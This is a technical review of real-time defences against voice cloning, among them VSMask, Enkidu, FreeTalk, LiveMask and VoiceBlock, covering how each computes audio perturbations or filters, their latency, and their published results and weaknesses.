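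The two results imply different amounts of protection. Picking one person out of many is easy to disrupt, because a small shift in the embedding can bring somebody else to the top of the list. At an equal error rate of 36%, the software still decides correctly in almost two thirds of cases, so much of the speaker's identity remains in the protected speech. *Adversarial Perturbation Prediction for Real-Time Protection of Speech Privacy* reports both figures for the protected speech itself, and a clone made from it could resemble the speaker more or less than that speech does.

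Song, Lin and colleagues (2025) later applied forecasting to phone motion sensors in *Privacy on the Fly*. Readings from these sensors can reveal a user's sex or age to any app that collects them. Their network receives past readings and outputs perturbations for the next ones, much as Camouflage does with speech. On data from activities such as walking, jogging and climbing stairs, software that infers sex had an equal error rate of 8.3% without protection. A universal perturbation raised it to 13.5%, PGD on past readings to 25.9%, and forecasting to 41.7%. On data from mobile games, where the software distinguishes children from adults, the three methods ranked in the same order and forecasting reached 46.2%.

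These comparisons favour forecasting much more clearly than those of Xie and colleagues, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Song and colleagues list identical figures for PGD and a simpler, single-step method, so one set may be a copying error. Walking and jogging are also far more repetitive than speech, which makes the next second easier to predict.

Song and colleagues' most useful addition for speech is a training method that accounts for misaligned timing. An app may start its analysis at any moment, so its window will rarely line up with the blocks in which the network produces perturbations. During training, they join the previous block to the current one, slide a window across both, and compute the loss at each position. They then average the highest losses, which come from the positions where the protection works worst, and train the network to reduce that average. Voice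 cloning from a recorded call creates the same problem, because the cloner can take a sample from anywhere in the call.

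## VSMask step by step

VSMask combines Camouflage's forecasting with Attack-VC's objective. Wang and colleagues at Michigan State University presented it in 2023 at WiSec, a conference on the security of wireless and mobile networks. VSMask uses a neural network to forecast the perturbation for most of the speech, and a universal perturbation to cover the opening, before the first forecast is available.

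The defender has to train both parts against a particular cloning model. Most of the published details concern AdaIN-VC, a voice conversion model that Chou, Yeh and Lee (2019) introduced in *One-shot Voice Conversion by Separating Speaker and Content Representations with Instance Normalization*. Huang and colleagues had used the same model to test Attack-VC.

### From microphone to output

Once the software detects speech, it repeats five steps:

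1. It takes the latest 1.25 seconds of sound and converts them to a mel-spectrogram. This is a spectrogram whose frequency bands follow human hearing, with finer divisions at low frequencies than at high ones.
2. A neural network turns this grid into a smaller one, which is the perturbation for 0.4 seconds of speech still to come.
3. The network's last layer, a tanh function, keeps every element of the perturbation within the size limit.
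4. The software converts the perturbation to sound.
5. It adds that sound to the outgoing audio. Against an eavesdropper in the same room, it plays the sound through a loudspeaker instead.

The mel-spectrogram has to match the input format of the cloning model's speaker encoder. AdaIN-VC uses 512 frequency bands and starts a new frame, or column of the grid, every 12.5 milliseconds. The VSMask network for this model takes in 100 frames and outputs 32. These correspond to 1.25 and 0.4 seconds, matching the durations that Wang and colleagues give.

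The first seven blocks of the network shrink the grid. Each contains a convolution, which passes small filters over the grid and records how strongly each patch matches them. Each block halves the number of frames, rounding up, so 100 frames are reduced to 1. The last five of these blocks also halve the number of frequency bands, reducing 512 to 16. The 1.25 seconds of speech are now a single time step described by 8,192 numbers, down from 51,200. Five up-sampling blocks then each double both dimensions, producing 32 frames of 512 bands.

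Wang and colleagues adapted this design from Chiquier and colleagues' network. In their tests, versions with fewer layers did worse, and adding layers made little difference.

Converting the perturbation to sound and adding it to the voice is difficult because the result differs from the one in training. During training, the software adds the perturbation and the speech as spectrograms, grids of numbers that record how strong each frequency is but leave out its phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle. In a live call, it adds two sounds, and their phases affect the result. If two tones of the same frequency have strengths of 1 and 0.1, their sum can have any strength from 0.9 to 1.1, depending on how closely their peaks coincide. A negative element in the perturbation means less energy at some frequency. An added sound can reduce that energy only if it is out of phase with the speech,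 which the speaker has not yet produced.

Attack-VC avoids this problem because it converts the complete perturbed spectrogram to sound. Wang and colleagues do not explain how VSMask handles it. They added the perturbations to digital audio in their main test and played them into a room in another, so much of the effect evidently survives, though it may be weaker than it was in training.

### Training the network

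The network learns from finished recordings, as in Camouflage, but the speaker encoder of the cloning model takes the place of the speech recogniser. Training adjusts the network's internal settings θ to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

L(E(x + δ), E(y)) − λ · L(E(x + δ), E(x)), where δ = g(x_past; θ) and no element of δ is larger than ε in size.

This is the Attack-VC objective, except that the network g must generate δ from only earlier speech. Here x is the protected speaker's voice, y is the target speaker's voice, E is the speaker encoder, and L is the mean squared error.

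Wang and colleagues set λ to 1, ten times the value in Attack-VC, which makes the squared terms in the two distances cancel. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with the protected speaker at (1, 0) and the target speaker at (0, 1), the objective reduces to the first number of the embedding minus the second. Lower scores are better, and the target's embedding scores −1, while (−1, 2), well beyond it, scores −3. With a λ of 0.1, the best embedding would be (−0.11, 1.11), close to the target. The VSMask objective thus pushes the embedding from the protected speaker towards the target and past it. In practice, the size limit on δ probably prevents a large overshoot.

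The defender needs three things before training can begin:

- The structure and weights of the cloning model, because training computes gradients through its speaker encoder.
- Some clean recordings of the protected speaker.
- A recording of a target speaker. The defender can compare several candidates from public datasets and choose the one whose voice differs most.

Training takes minutes, whereas Camouflage needed days, probably because the VSMask network has to learn only one person's voice.

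However, each network protects only one speaker against one cloning model. A family of four wanting protection against three cloning models would need twelve networks. Their device would also have to recognise who was speaking and guess which model an attacker would use.

### The timeline

The table shows the first three forecasts for someone who starts speaking at 0 seconds. The third column allows 0.213 seconds for computation.

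| Forecast | Speech used as input | Ready at about | Speech covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.25 s | 1.46 s | 1.65 to 2.05 s |
| 2 | 0.40 to 1.65 s | 1.86 s | 2.05 to 2.45 s |
| 3 | 0.80 to 2.05 s | 2.26 s | 2.45 to 2.85 s |

The input window moves forward 0.4 seconds at a time, which is also the length of each forecast, so the forecasts join up without gaps. Each forecast is ready about 0.19 seconds before the software needs it, and is finished before the input for the next one is complete. Wang and colleagues call the 0.4 seconds between input and output a time delay, but it does not delay the voice.

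Each forecast must suit sounds that come 0.4 to 0.8 seconds after its input ends. By then the speaker has usually moved on to another syllable or word, so the network cannot simply fit the perturbation to the last sound it received.

Converting sound to a mel-spectrogram and back takes about 200 of the 213 milliseconds. According to Chou and colleagues, AdaIN-VC reconstructs sound with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which estimates the missing phase in 100 iterations. If VSMask does the same, the algorithm probably accounts for much of the time, and a faster method would allow a shorter forecast distance.

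The timeline leaves out the time the software needs to detect that someone has started speaking. Any lag in detection would leave the first sounds without a perturbation and delay the later steps.

### Covering the first 1.65 seconds

No forecast covers the first 1.65 seconds. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a speaker says "please protect my speech from voice synthesis". The forecasts start at "my speech", so an attacker could extract "please protect" and clone the voice from those two words.

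AdaIN-VC can use even such a short clip. The model accepts samples of any length, and the unprotected opening would be slightly longer than the 1.6-second (128-frame) segments that Chou and colleagues trained it on.

An unprotected opening would help even an attacker who used a longer sample, because AdaIN-VC's speaker encoder averages its features over time. As a rough illustration, suppose the embedding were a plain average over the whole sample. Suppose also that the opening has the protected speaker's embedding, (1, 0), and that the forecasts move the rest all the way to the target's, (0, 1). The opening makes up 55% of a three-second sample, so the average would be (0.55, 0.45), with a cosine score of 0.77 against the protected speaker. In an eight-second sample, the score would still be just above 0.25, enough to pass verification in the VSMask tests.

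To close this gap, Wang and colleagues compute a universal perturbation of the same length as the opening, which they call a header. They cut recordings of the protected speaker into 1.65-second clips x₁, x₂ and so on, then use PGD to find the one perturbation δ_h that makes this sum over all the clips as small as possible:

Σ [L(E(xᵢ + δ_h), E(y)) − λ · L(E(xᵢ + δ_h), E(xᵢ))], with no element of δ_h larger than ε in size.

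PGD is practical here because it runs before the call, and the software can add the resulting perturbation as soon as it detects speech. The idea came from speech recognition research, where one fixed perturbation made a recogniser output a chosen word, such as "yes" or "no", whatever the speaker said. Those perturbations worked best on short speech, which suits an opening of under two seconds.

Wang and colleagues compute the header and add it to all the training recordings before they train the network. The network therefore learns to produce forecasts that work with the header.

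The VSMask paper does not test an attacker who clones from the opening alone, although this is the attack the header is meant to stop. The header also shares a weakness that the paper points out in repeated patterns. Because the header is always the same, an attacker with recordings of many openings might be able to estimate and subtract it.

### The main experiment

For the main test, Wang and colleagues picked 30 men and 30 women at random from VCTK, a collection of recordings of 109 English speakers with various accents reading sentences. They used AdaIN-VC to make 100 clones of each person's voice and scored them with SpeechBrain at its default threshold of 0.25. The target speaker was always of the opposite sex to the protected speaker.

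The experiments compared VSMask with three other treatments of the sample. The first added random noise, the second repeated the header as a fixed pattern, and the third ran PGD on the finished recording for 1,500 iterations, which gives an idea of the best achievable result. The ranges in the table cover the four combinations of male and female voices, since both the person whose speech AdaIN-VC converts and the person whose voice it imitates can be of either sex.

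| Sample given to AdaIN-VC | Size limit | Average similarity score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected speech | | 0.546 to 0.612 | 86.0% to 93.2% |
| Random noise | 0.15 | 0.473 to 0.538 | 81.5% to 89.0% |
| Repeated fixed pattern | 0.12 | 0.156 to 0.203 | 8.6% to 12.5% |
| PGD on the finished recording | 0.10 | 0.049 to 0.085 | 0% |
| VSMask | 0.10 | 0.056 to 0.104 | 0% |

The VSMask limit varies a little with frequency to make the noise less noticeable, from 0.085 to 0.115.

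Random noise barely helps, even at one and a half times VSMask's size limit. It stopped all the clones only above a limit of 0.4, where people could no longer understand the speech. The perturbation therefore has to target the speaker encoder.

VSMask achieves 96% to 99% of PGD's reduction in similarity, depending on the speakers' sexes. In Camouflage, which was designed to prevent transcription, forecasting achieved only 77% of PGD's effect. This fits the expectation that forecasting is easier against cloning than against transcription. However, PGD's result is not a strict upper limit, and Wang and colleagues note that more iterations would improve it.

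More surprisingly, the repeated pattern achieves between 75% and 79% of PGD's reduction in similarity without using the live speech, although Wang and colleagues call its performance "unsatisfying". Its size limit was somewhat higher, but they had optimised it for single 1.65-second clips, so a pattern designed for repetition might do better.

The remaining gap still matters if an attacker can try more than once. At a 10% success rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would get a clone past verification about 65% of the time.

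It is unclear how much of VSMask's advantage over the pattern comes from forecasting. The network might produce nearly the same perturbation whatever a speaker says, and still do better than the pattern because Wang and colleagues trained it on longer speech. Chiquier and colleagues tested for this by swapping perturbations between recordings, but there is no such test for VSMask. A comparison with PGD on past audio would also have been useful. Wang and colleagues list an "online PGD" among the comparison methods in their conference slides, but neither the slides nor the paper gives a result for it.

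VSMask also made the real speaker harder to verify. Verification software recognised the speaker in 98.8% of unprotected recordings but in only 68.5% of protected ones, and the average similarity score fell from 0.780 to 0.429. The clones' scores fell further, from between 0.5 and 0.6 to about 0.1 or less. If the perturbation reached the verification software, anyone who logs in to an account by voice could expect to be refused almost a third of the time.

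No clone passed for any of the 60 speakers, an attack success rate of 0%, and a smaller listening test supported this result. But with a sample of this size, the attack could still work on up to about 5% of speakers in general, at the 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues also do not explain how they divided each person's recordings between training and testing. If the two sets overlapped, the network may have done better than it would on new speech.

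### Two more cloning models

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on two other models. AutoVC, from *AUTOVC* by Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), is another voice conversion model. SV2TTS, from *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* by Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), generates speech from text. For AutoVC, Wang and colleagues made 50 clones per speaker, each by converting speech from someone of the same sex as the speaker. For SV2TTS, they made 50 clones of each of 60 speakers from the audiobook collection LibriSpeech.

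Without protection, more than 90% of the AutoVC clones passed verification, and SV2TTS had the highest success rate of the three models. With VSMask, no AutoVC or SV2TTS clones passed.

Wang and colleagues think SV2TTS is both the most convincing of the three and the easiest to disrupt because it takes the voice entirely from the victim's sample. Voice conversion keeps traces of the person who spoke the words, which makes the result less like the victim. SV2TTS starts from text, so it produces a closer clone when the sample is clean, but perturbing the sample also degrades its output more.

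These results show that VSMask can mislead more than one kind of speaker encoder. AdaIN-VC's encoder averages over the sample, while AutoVC's processes the frames in order and uses its final state. But the idea for AutoVC's encoder came partly from SV2TTS, so the three models are less varied than they might seem.

All these tests were white-box. Wang and colleagues trained a network against each model's speaker encoder and then used the same model for the cloning. When they trained against one model and cloned with another, some clones passed. *ClearMask* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, describes VSMask as a white-box defence with limited transferability.

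The three models are also old, dating from 2018 and 2019. Each reduces the sample to a single speaker embedding, which the VSMask objective acts on. Many current models also use audio tokens or the sample's spectrogram, which the objective does not cover, so a defender would need to extend the objective and train a new network.

Wang and colleagues trained and tested only on recordings longer than three seconds, because some shorter ones didn't give the network enough audio to start forecasting. This leaves out short voice messages. A two-second message would contain 1.65 seconds of header and 0.35 seconds of forecast perturbation, so its protection would depend mostly on the header.

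## Patterns and filters prepared in advance

A simpler approach than forecasting from recent speech is to learn one change that suits a particular speaker and apply it to everything they say. VSMask's repeated header was a basic version of this and achieved about three quarters of PGD's effect. Enkidu and FreeTalk add a noise pattern designed to be repeated, and LiveMask passes the voice through a fixed filter.

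### How Enkidu learns its pattern

Enkidu's pattern is a spectrogram of 120 frames whose elements are complex numbers, which can record the phase of a frequency as well as its strength. VSMask's perturbation records only strength. Using complex numbers removes a mismatch between training and use, because adding two complex spectrograms gives the same result as adding the two sounds. The pattern therefore changes a live voice in the same way as it changed the training recordings.

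Feng and colleagues assume that the defender knows nothing about the attacker's cloning model. Their surrogate is the encoder of a speaker verification system, which has to pick up many of the same features of a voice as a cloning model's speaker encoder. The objective is to choose the pattern δ that makes this quantity as small as possible, on average over the speaker's recordings:

−D(E(p), E(x)) + λ · D(p, x)

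Here x is a clean recording, p is the same recording with the pattern added, E is the verification encoder and D is a distance. The first term pushes the embedding away from the protected speaker, and the second keeps the sound close to the original, as the size limit ε does in VSMask. The published formula has no minus sign, but this must be an error, since training would then keep the two embeddings close together.

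There is no target speaker, so the clones may be noisy but recognisable, as they were in VSMask's test without a target.

Training starts from random noise and repeats these steps:

1. Smooth the pattern by averaging each value with its neighbours over five frames.
2. Lay copies of it end to end along a recording, starting at a random point within the first 120 frames.
3. Leave out some of the copies at random.
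4. Convert the result to sound, add a little noise and timing jitter, and compute the embedding.
5. After going through all the recordings, adjust the pattern in the direction that lowers the objective.

The random starts keep the pattern from depending on a particular frame coinciding with a particular syllable, which nobody can arrange in a call. Leaving out copies means the remaining ones have to work without them, which should help when an attacker clones from a short excerpt.

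Feng and colleagues also offer a proof that shifting the speech in time leaves the protection unchanged, but they assume that the pattern shifts with the speech. The pattern actually starts whenever the software starts it, so the proof holds only for shifts by a whole number of copies of the pattern. The random starts used in training are a better reason to expect the pattern to tolerate bad timing.

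### From spectrogram to a loop of sound

To protect a recording, the software converts it to a complex spectrogram, adds copies of the pattern from beginning to end, and converts the result back to sound. It no longer shifts the pattern or leaves out copies.

A live system could skip both conversions. Because adding the spectrograms is equivalent to adding the sounds, the software could convert the pattern to sound once, store it, and add it to the microphone signal in a loop. This takes one addition per audio sample and no waiting, and the loop can already be running when the speaker starts talking. Feng and colleagues don't describe this version, and their results come from saved files rather than a live stream.

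The loop's length depends on the frame spacing. *FreeTalk* (Pu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a related paper by much of the same team, uses a spacing of 32 milliseconds. At that spacing, 120 frames last 3.84 seconds.

Enkidu's published pseudocode adds only whole copies of the pattern. If its frames have the same spacing, a 4.94-second recording, the average length in the test, would get one copy and have no protection for its last 1.1 seconds. A recording shorter than 3.84 seconds would get no protection. A formula elsewhere in the paper continues the pattern to the end of the recording, so it is unclear which version produced the results. The problem would not arise in a live loop.

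### Two protection rates

Feng and colleagues measure protection in two ways, both using speaker verification:

- The shallow protection rate is the share of clones that verification does not match to the protected recording they came from.
- The deep protection rate is the share of clones that verification does not match to the speaker's original, unprotected recording.

The deep rate is 100% minus the attack success rate. It is the more important of the two rates because the people and systems an attacker wants to fool can usually compare a clone with the real voice.

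The shallow rate can be high even if the protection fails completely. Suppose, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, that the real voice has the embedding (1, 0) and the pattern moves the protected recording to (0, 1), but a cloning model still reproduces the real voice perfectly. The clone's embedding is (1, 0), at right angles to the protected recording's, so it counts as a successful defense under the shallow rate. Enkidu's training makes this more likely because it pushes the protected recording's embedding away from the real voice's. Protection with a high shallow rate would be useful mainly against a system that had enrolled the speaker from protected speech.

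### Enkidu's results

Feng and colleagues tested the pattern on six speech synthesis models and five verification systems. The table shows averages over the six models. The paper's text gives different averages for the last row, 87.67% for the shallow rate and 68.12% for the deep rate, but the individual results in the paper's main table support the figures given here.

| Verification system | Unprotected clones rejected | Shallow protection rate | Deep protection rate |
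|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 23.5% | 98.9% | 69.0% |
| X-Vector | 7.3% | 72.4% | 20.1% |
| ResNet | 35.5% | 72.4% | 77.6% |
| ERes2Net | 49.5% | 88.5% | 96.6% |
| CAM++ | 31.3% | 77.0% | 80.5% |
| Average | 29.4% | 81.8% | 68.7% |

ECAPA-TDNN, the model behind the SpeechBrain speaker verification used in the VSMask tests, accepted 31% of the clones made from protected speech. With VSMask's repeated header, it accepted about 10%, but the designers had optimised that header against the model that did the cloning. X-Vector accepted about 80% of Enkidu's clones. Its results are weaker evidence of how the clones sound because it is the least accurate of the five systems, with an equal error rate of 6.8% compared with 0.8% to 1.2% for the others.

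All the test recordings come from one speaker in LibriSpeech, and the percentages rise in steps of 1/29, which implies about 29 test clips. With so few clips, a result of 69% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 83% for this speaker. How well the method works for other people is unknown.

The right baseline is also uncertain. If verification would have rejected 29.4% of the clones anyway, the pattern's contribution is smaller than the deep rate. However, Feng and colleagues chose utterances with "perfect alignment between the original recording and its TTS-cloned version". This may mean that they kept only utterances whose unprotected clones passed every verification system, in which case the baseline is zero. A result for FastPitch, one of the six models, fits this reading. With the pattern at a quarter of its usual strength, the average deep rate was 23%, lower than the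 29% of unprotected FastPitch clones that verification rejected in the wider set.

The amount of training speech also matters. Although Feng and colleagues call the method few-shot, their main results come from training on 70 utterances. With 10 utterances, or about 50 seconds of speech, the shallow rate on ECAPA-TDNN fell to 36%.

Tests in French and Chinese produced rates near 100%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works across languages, but the cloning models more likely copied French and Chinese speakers badly, with or without protection. V-Cloak, which disguises the speaker's identity, had a deep rate of only 14.7% on ECAPA-TDNN in English but reached 96% in French and 100% in Chinese.

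### How single-speaker models could clone a voice

Feng and colleagues list all six synthesis models as trained on LJSpeech, a set of recordings of one woman reading aloud. This is probably an error for YourTTS, a multi-speaker model that can imitate a voice from a sample. The other five (Speedy-Speech, FastPitch, Glow-TTS and two versions of Tacotron 2) normally produce only the voice they were trained on, and Feng and colleagues do not explain how they cloned other voices with them.

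The answer is probably in *Synthesizing speech*, a documentation page for Coqui TTS, the toolkit that supplied the models. It describes a function that lets any model in the toolkit clone a voice. The model first generates speech from the text in its default voice, and then FreeVC, a separate voice conversion model, changes that speech to match a sample of the target voice.

If Feng and colleagues used this function, FreeVC did the cloning in five of the six tests, and the experiment covered only two cloning systems, FreeVC and YourTTS. The results are consistent with this. The average deep rate was 71.7% in the YourTTS test and between 64.1% and 75.9% in the other five.

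### FreeTalk's shorter loop

FreeTalk is mainly a method for finished recordings, but its per-speaker mode closely resembles Enkidu. Unlike Enkidu's, its objective uses cosine similarity, so training has to change the direction of the embedding. FreeTalk also randomly leaves out copies of the pattern during use as well as in training, which is meant to make the pattern harder to work out. It then applies a Wiener filter, a standard noise reduction method, to the protected speech. The filter's effect depends on the speech, so a live version could not simply add a stored loop.

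Pu and colleagues tested this mode on YourTTS with patterns of two lengths. They trained the patterns on ECAPA-TDNN, so the table shows the average deep protection rate on the other three verification systems, ResNet, ERes2Net and CAM++.

| Noise level | 30 frames (0.96 s) | 120 frames (3.84 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 93% |

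The short pattern gives much better protection at the lowest noise levels. Pu and colleagues suspect that many recordings were too short for the long one. They also note that a shorter pattern adds louder noise at the same nominal level, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. In Enkidu's own tests, a 30-frame pattern again did better than the 120-frame default, with a deep rate of 100% on most of the verification systems. But patterns of 240 to 300 frames also did well.

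These results, too, come from a single speaker. The individual percentages are again consistent with a test set of 29 clips, and the two papers may well have used the same recordings. Such a small test set would also explain why the rates do not rise steadily with the noise level.

### One pattern for many speakers

Enkidu and FreeTalk need recordings of each person they protect. *CloneShield* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with one perturbation for a group of recordings by different speakers. A change that helps protect one voice may weaken the protection of another, so training that only lowered the average loss could leave the harder voices poorly protected.

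They compute a separate gradient for each recording and combine the gradients using weights that add up to 1. The algorithm chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. A small step against this gradient improves the protection of every recording. When no such step exists, the combined gradient is zero.

A perturbation like this could run live, and a new user would not have to record anything first. But CloneShield has a second stage, which adjusts the perturbation for each recording to make it less audible while keeping the clones poor. This stage needs the finished recording and repeatedly runs the cloning model on it. Li and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.08 between the clones and the real speakers, but they tested the complete method, so the result doesn't show how well the shared perturbation alone would work in a call.

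### LiveMask's filter

LiveMask changes the voice without adding noise. It is the live version of ClearMask, which Wang and colleagues designed for finished recordings. ClearMask has three stages:

- Spectrogram masking removes the 12 frequencies whose loss most changes the mel-spectrogram.
- Audio style transfer alters the texture of the sound, using settings that shift the speaker embedding a lot for little audible distortion.
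- Reverberation adds very short echoes, optimised to mislead speaker encoders.

The three stages take about a minute per recording. LiveMask leaves out style transfer, which needs the whole recording, and prepares the other two in advance from 150 seconds of the speaker's voice.

For the masking stage, the software chooses 16 frequency bands to remove from everything the speaker says. At the paper's settings, each band is about 23 hertz wide, so together they cover 375 of the signal's 24,000 hertz. The software chooses them by how much removing them changes the mel-spectrogram, summed over all the training speech. This requires no cloning model, so the effect does not depend on the details of a surrogate model.

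The second stage starts from a room impulse response, a recording of how a short click echoes in a real room. An operation called convolution combines this response with speech, so it sounds as if the person were in that room. LiveMask's response lasts 30 milliseconds, or 1,440 samples at 48,000 samples a second. Each output sample is a weighted sum of the current input sample and the 1,439 before it, and the response supplies the weights. The ear generally merges echoes this short with the original sound.

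The software then adjusts the response h by a small amount δ, chosen to make this sum as small as possible over the training clips:

Σ [L(y, x′ᵢ ∗ (h + δ)) − L(xᵢ, x′ᵢ ∗ (h + δ))], with no element of δ larger than ε in size.

In this formula, xᵢ is a clean clip, x′ᵢ is the same clip without the 16 frequencies, y is a recording of the target speaker, and ∗ is convolution. L measures the distance between speaker embeddings, combined over the encoders of three surrogate models: AdaIN-VC, AutoVC and SV2TTS. The objective is essentially the same as VSMask's, with a filter in place of added noise. Speaker recognition software automatically picks a target voice as different as possible from the speaker's.

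A fixed filter still responds to the speech to some extent, because its echoes are made from the speaker's own voice. They get louder when the speaker does and fade during pauses, whereas Enkidu's loop stays at the same level throughout.

### How much a fixed filter loses

Wang and colleagues tested ClearMask and LiveMask on three models they had not used as surrogates. The evaluation set had 20 recordings from each of 100 speakers. The table shows the share of clones that SpeechBrain's verification rejected.

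| Treatment of the sample | YourTTS | DiffVC | AGAIN-VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| Masking, chosen for each recording | 75.6% | 71.3% | 84.0% |
| Masking, fixed (LiveMask) | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.4% |
| Reverberation, optimised for each recording | 83.5% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| Reverberation, fixed (LiveMask) | 83.5% | 89.4% | 93.6% |
| Both, for each recording | 98.4% | 98.0% | 100% |
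| Both, fixed (LiveMask) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |

Fixing the masked frequencies in advance reduces protection by between 5 and 9 percentage points. A voice's energy is concentrated at multiples of its pitch, which changes as the person talks, so a fixed frequency will sometimes contain little energy to remove. Fixing the reverberation in advance makes almost no difference. The two fixed stages together did slightly better than the two adapted to each recording, probably because LiveMask makes stronger changes than ClearMask. It removes 16 frequencies rather than 12, and its limit on the adjustment to the response is looser.

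Leaving out style transfer also did little harm. On finished recordings, the rejection rate on YourTTS was 98.4% with the other two stages alone and 99.8% with all three.

The rejection rates are higher than the similarity scores would suggest. YourTTS clones of speech protected by LiveMask had an average score of 0.154, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 12% would exceed the 0.25 threshold, but verification accepted only 0.3%. Both figures can be right if many scores lie just below the threshold, in which case a slightly more lenient system might accept far more clones. A second system, from the speaker identification service Soniox, rejected all the clones of protected speech, but it is stricter and also rejected 26.4% of the YourTTS clones made from unprotected speech.

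The tests on commercial services are the best evidence that LiveMask works against unfamiliar models, since the defender did not know how these services worked. Wang and colleagues joined protected recordings into longer samples and uploaded them to ElevenLabs and Play.ht. SpeechBrain's verification rejected 98.8% of the resulting clones from ElevenLabs and 97.4% of those from Play.ht. For clones of unprotected speech, the figures were 1.0% and 0%. Soniox again rejected all the clones of protected speech.

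Even so, an attacker who made ten independent attempts with Play.ht would have about a 23% chance of getting a clone past SpeechBrain. The results apply to the services as they were in 2025, and their models may have changed since.

The method also worked in other languages. On YourTTS, verification rejected 99.6% of protected clones in Mandarin and 99.0% in Spanish, compared with fewer than 8% of unprotected clones in either language. Enkidu's language tests did not include an unprotected baseline.

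### The 30-millisecond delay

Wang and colleagues estimate LiveMask's delay at about 30 milliseconds, based on the length of the room response rather than a measurement from microphone to output. They reason that a device can filter and convolve the speech as it arrives, so only the response itself adds delay.

A room response can be long without adding much delay, because the direct sound comes at its start and the echoes follow. A device can therefore output the voice almost immediately and add the echoes afterwards. Convolution needs only the previous 30 milliseconds of speech, which the device already has.

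Masking may take longer, because software that converts audio to a spectrogram to remove frequencies has to wait for each window of samples to fill. The spectrogram in the paper has 1,025 frequency bins, which normally means a window of 2,048 samples, or 43 milliseconds at LiveMask's sampling rate. A filter that works sample by sample could avoid this wait, but it would change the sound slightly differently from the one in the tests. Audio drivers would add delay in either case.

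The total could still fit into the 70 milliseconds or so that a mobile call leaves for protection software.

The reverberation also needs little computing power. Multiplying 1,440 weights by 48,000 samples a second gives about 70 million operations a second, the figure Wang and colleagues report. They put the capacity of a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, at 3 billion operations a second, so the reverberation would use less than 3% of it.

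### What a fixed change gives up

A prepared pattern or filter needs no forecast or graphics processor, and it leaves no unprotected opening. A device too slow to run VSMask could still add a loop of noise. But the speaker has to supply one to six minutes of clean speech beforehand, and the pattern or filter has to work for whatever they later say, however they say it. Enkidu and LiveMask both derive their patterns or filters from recordings of people reading aloud, so their protection might be weaker for someone who is shouting, laughing or hoarse.

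Another drawback is that repeating a pattern gives an attacker more information with every recording. Suppose a noise loop lasts 3.84 seconds and has 1% of the energy of the speech. An hour of recorded calls contains about 940 copies. If the attacker lines them up and averages them, the pattern stays the same, but the speech differs each time and mostly cancels out, leaving about 0.1% of its original energy. Subtracting this average from the recordings would remove the pattern and leave an error with about a tenth of the pattern's energy.

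Ten minutes of speech would not be enough for an attacker to work out the pattern by averaging, because the speech left after averaging would still have about 0.6% of its original energy, not much less than the pattern's. But a loop of 0.96 seconds repeats four times as often, so the attacker needs only a quarter as much speech. FreeTalk's short pattern protects better at low noise levels but would be quicker to work out. Sound compression and changes in volume would make the averaging harder in practice.

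The obvious precaution is to change the pattern regularly, perhaps for every call. The speaker could reuse the same training recordings, so each new pattern would only take more computing time between calls. Changing it for every call would limit the attacker to averaging audio from a single conversation.

LiveMask gives an attacker less to subtract, since its echoes change with the speech and the frequencies it removes are no longer in the recording. But it can protect only speech that passes through the device, whereas a loudspeaker could also play Enkidu's loop into a room.

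## Computing the change from speech held back briefly

A device that briefly delays the voice can compute a change for sounds it has already recorded, so it doesn't have to predict them, as VSMask does, or use one pattern for everything a person says, as Enkidu does. The listener hears the voice late, by at least the length of each block of speech plus the time needed to process it. Existing methods add between about a twentieth of a second and more than ten seconds. Researchers built the fastest ones to defeat speaker recognition software, which doesn't necessarily mean they also prevent cloning.

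### VoiceBlock's moving filter

O'Reilly, Bugler and colleagues (2022), in *VoiceBlock*, trained a neural network to filter a voice as it passes through a device. They wanted to stop surveillance systems from finding a person's calls in a large database, while leaving the voice familiar to human listeners. LiveMask's filter stays the same throughout a call, but VoiceBlock's changes 125 times a second:

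1. The software cuts the sound into frames of 16 milliseconds, each starting 8 milliseconds after the one before.
2. For each frame, it measures the pitch and loudness and estimates which speech sound the person is making.
3. A network with a running memory of earlier frames combines this information with the next five frames. It also receives an embedding of the speaker, computed beforehand from less than a minute of speech.
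4. The network outputs a gain for each of 128 frequency bands, between 0.5 and 1.5. The filter multiplies the strength of each band by its gain.

The filter only strengthens or weakens existing sound, so it adds no noise during pauses. One network works for every speaker because the embedding identifies which voice to disguise, whereas a VSMask network protects only one person.

Training pushes the embedding of the filtered speech away from the speaker's, without a target speaker. It minimises this quantity, plus a penalty for audible changes:

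max(P − D(g(u), u) + κ, 0)

Here u is the original speech, g(u) is the filtered speech, and D is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. P is a distance at which roughly a quarter of strangers would resemble the filtered speech more than the speaker's own recordings do, and κ is a safety margin. Once the filtered speech is far enough from the original, this term is zero and training optimizes only sound quality.

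Waiting for the five later frames gives a theoretical delay of 56 milliseconds. The live version processes four frames (40 milliseconds of speech) at a time, which takes 8 to 10 milliseconds on a single thread of an ordinary laptop processor. Waiting for those four frames and the five after them would bring the delay to roughly 90 milliseconds. Allowing 80 milliseconds for a mobile network brings the total to about 170, slightly more than the 150 that ITU-T recommends but well within its upper limit of 400.

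Looking ahead to the next few sounds may not be worth the added delay, since it seems to do little to help disguise a voice. Without the look-ahead, the theoretical delay is only 16 milliseconds, and recognition software identifies the right speaker in 4% of cases instead of 3%.

O'Reilly and colleagues tested the filter on a database of 1,251 speakers. The recognition model used to train the filter identified the right person in 99% of unfiltered recordings and 3% of filtered ones. The accuracy of a second model, not used in training, fell from 96% to 35%. With a looped noise pattern instead, the two models' accuracy was 9% and 48%, so the moving filter worked better against both. Filtered speech still carries a lot of identifying information, since the second model could pick the right person out of 1,251 about a third of the time.

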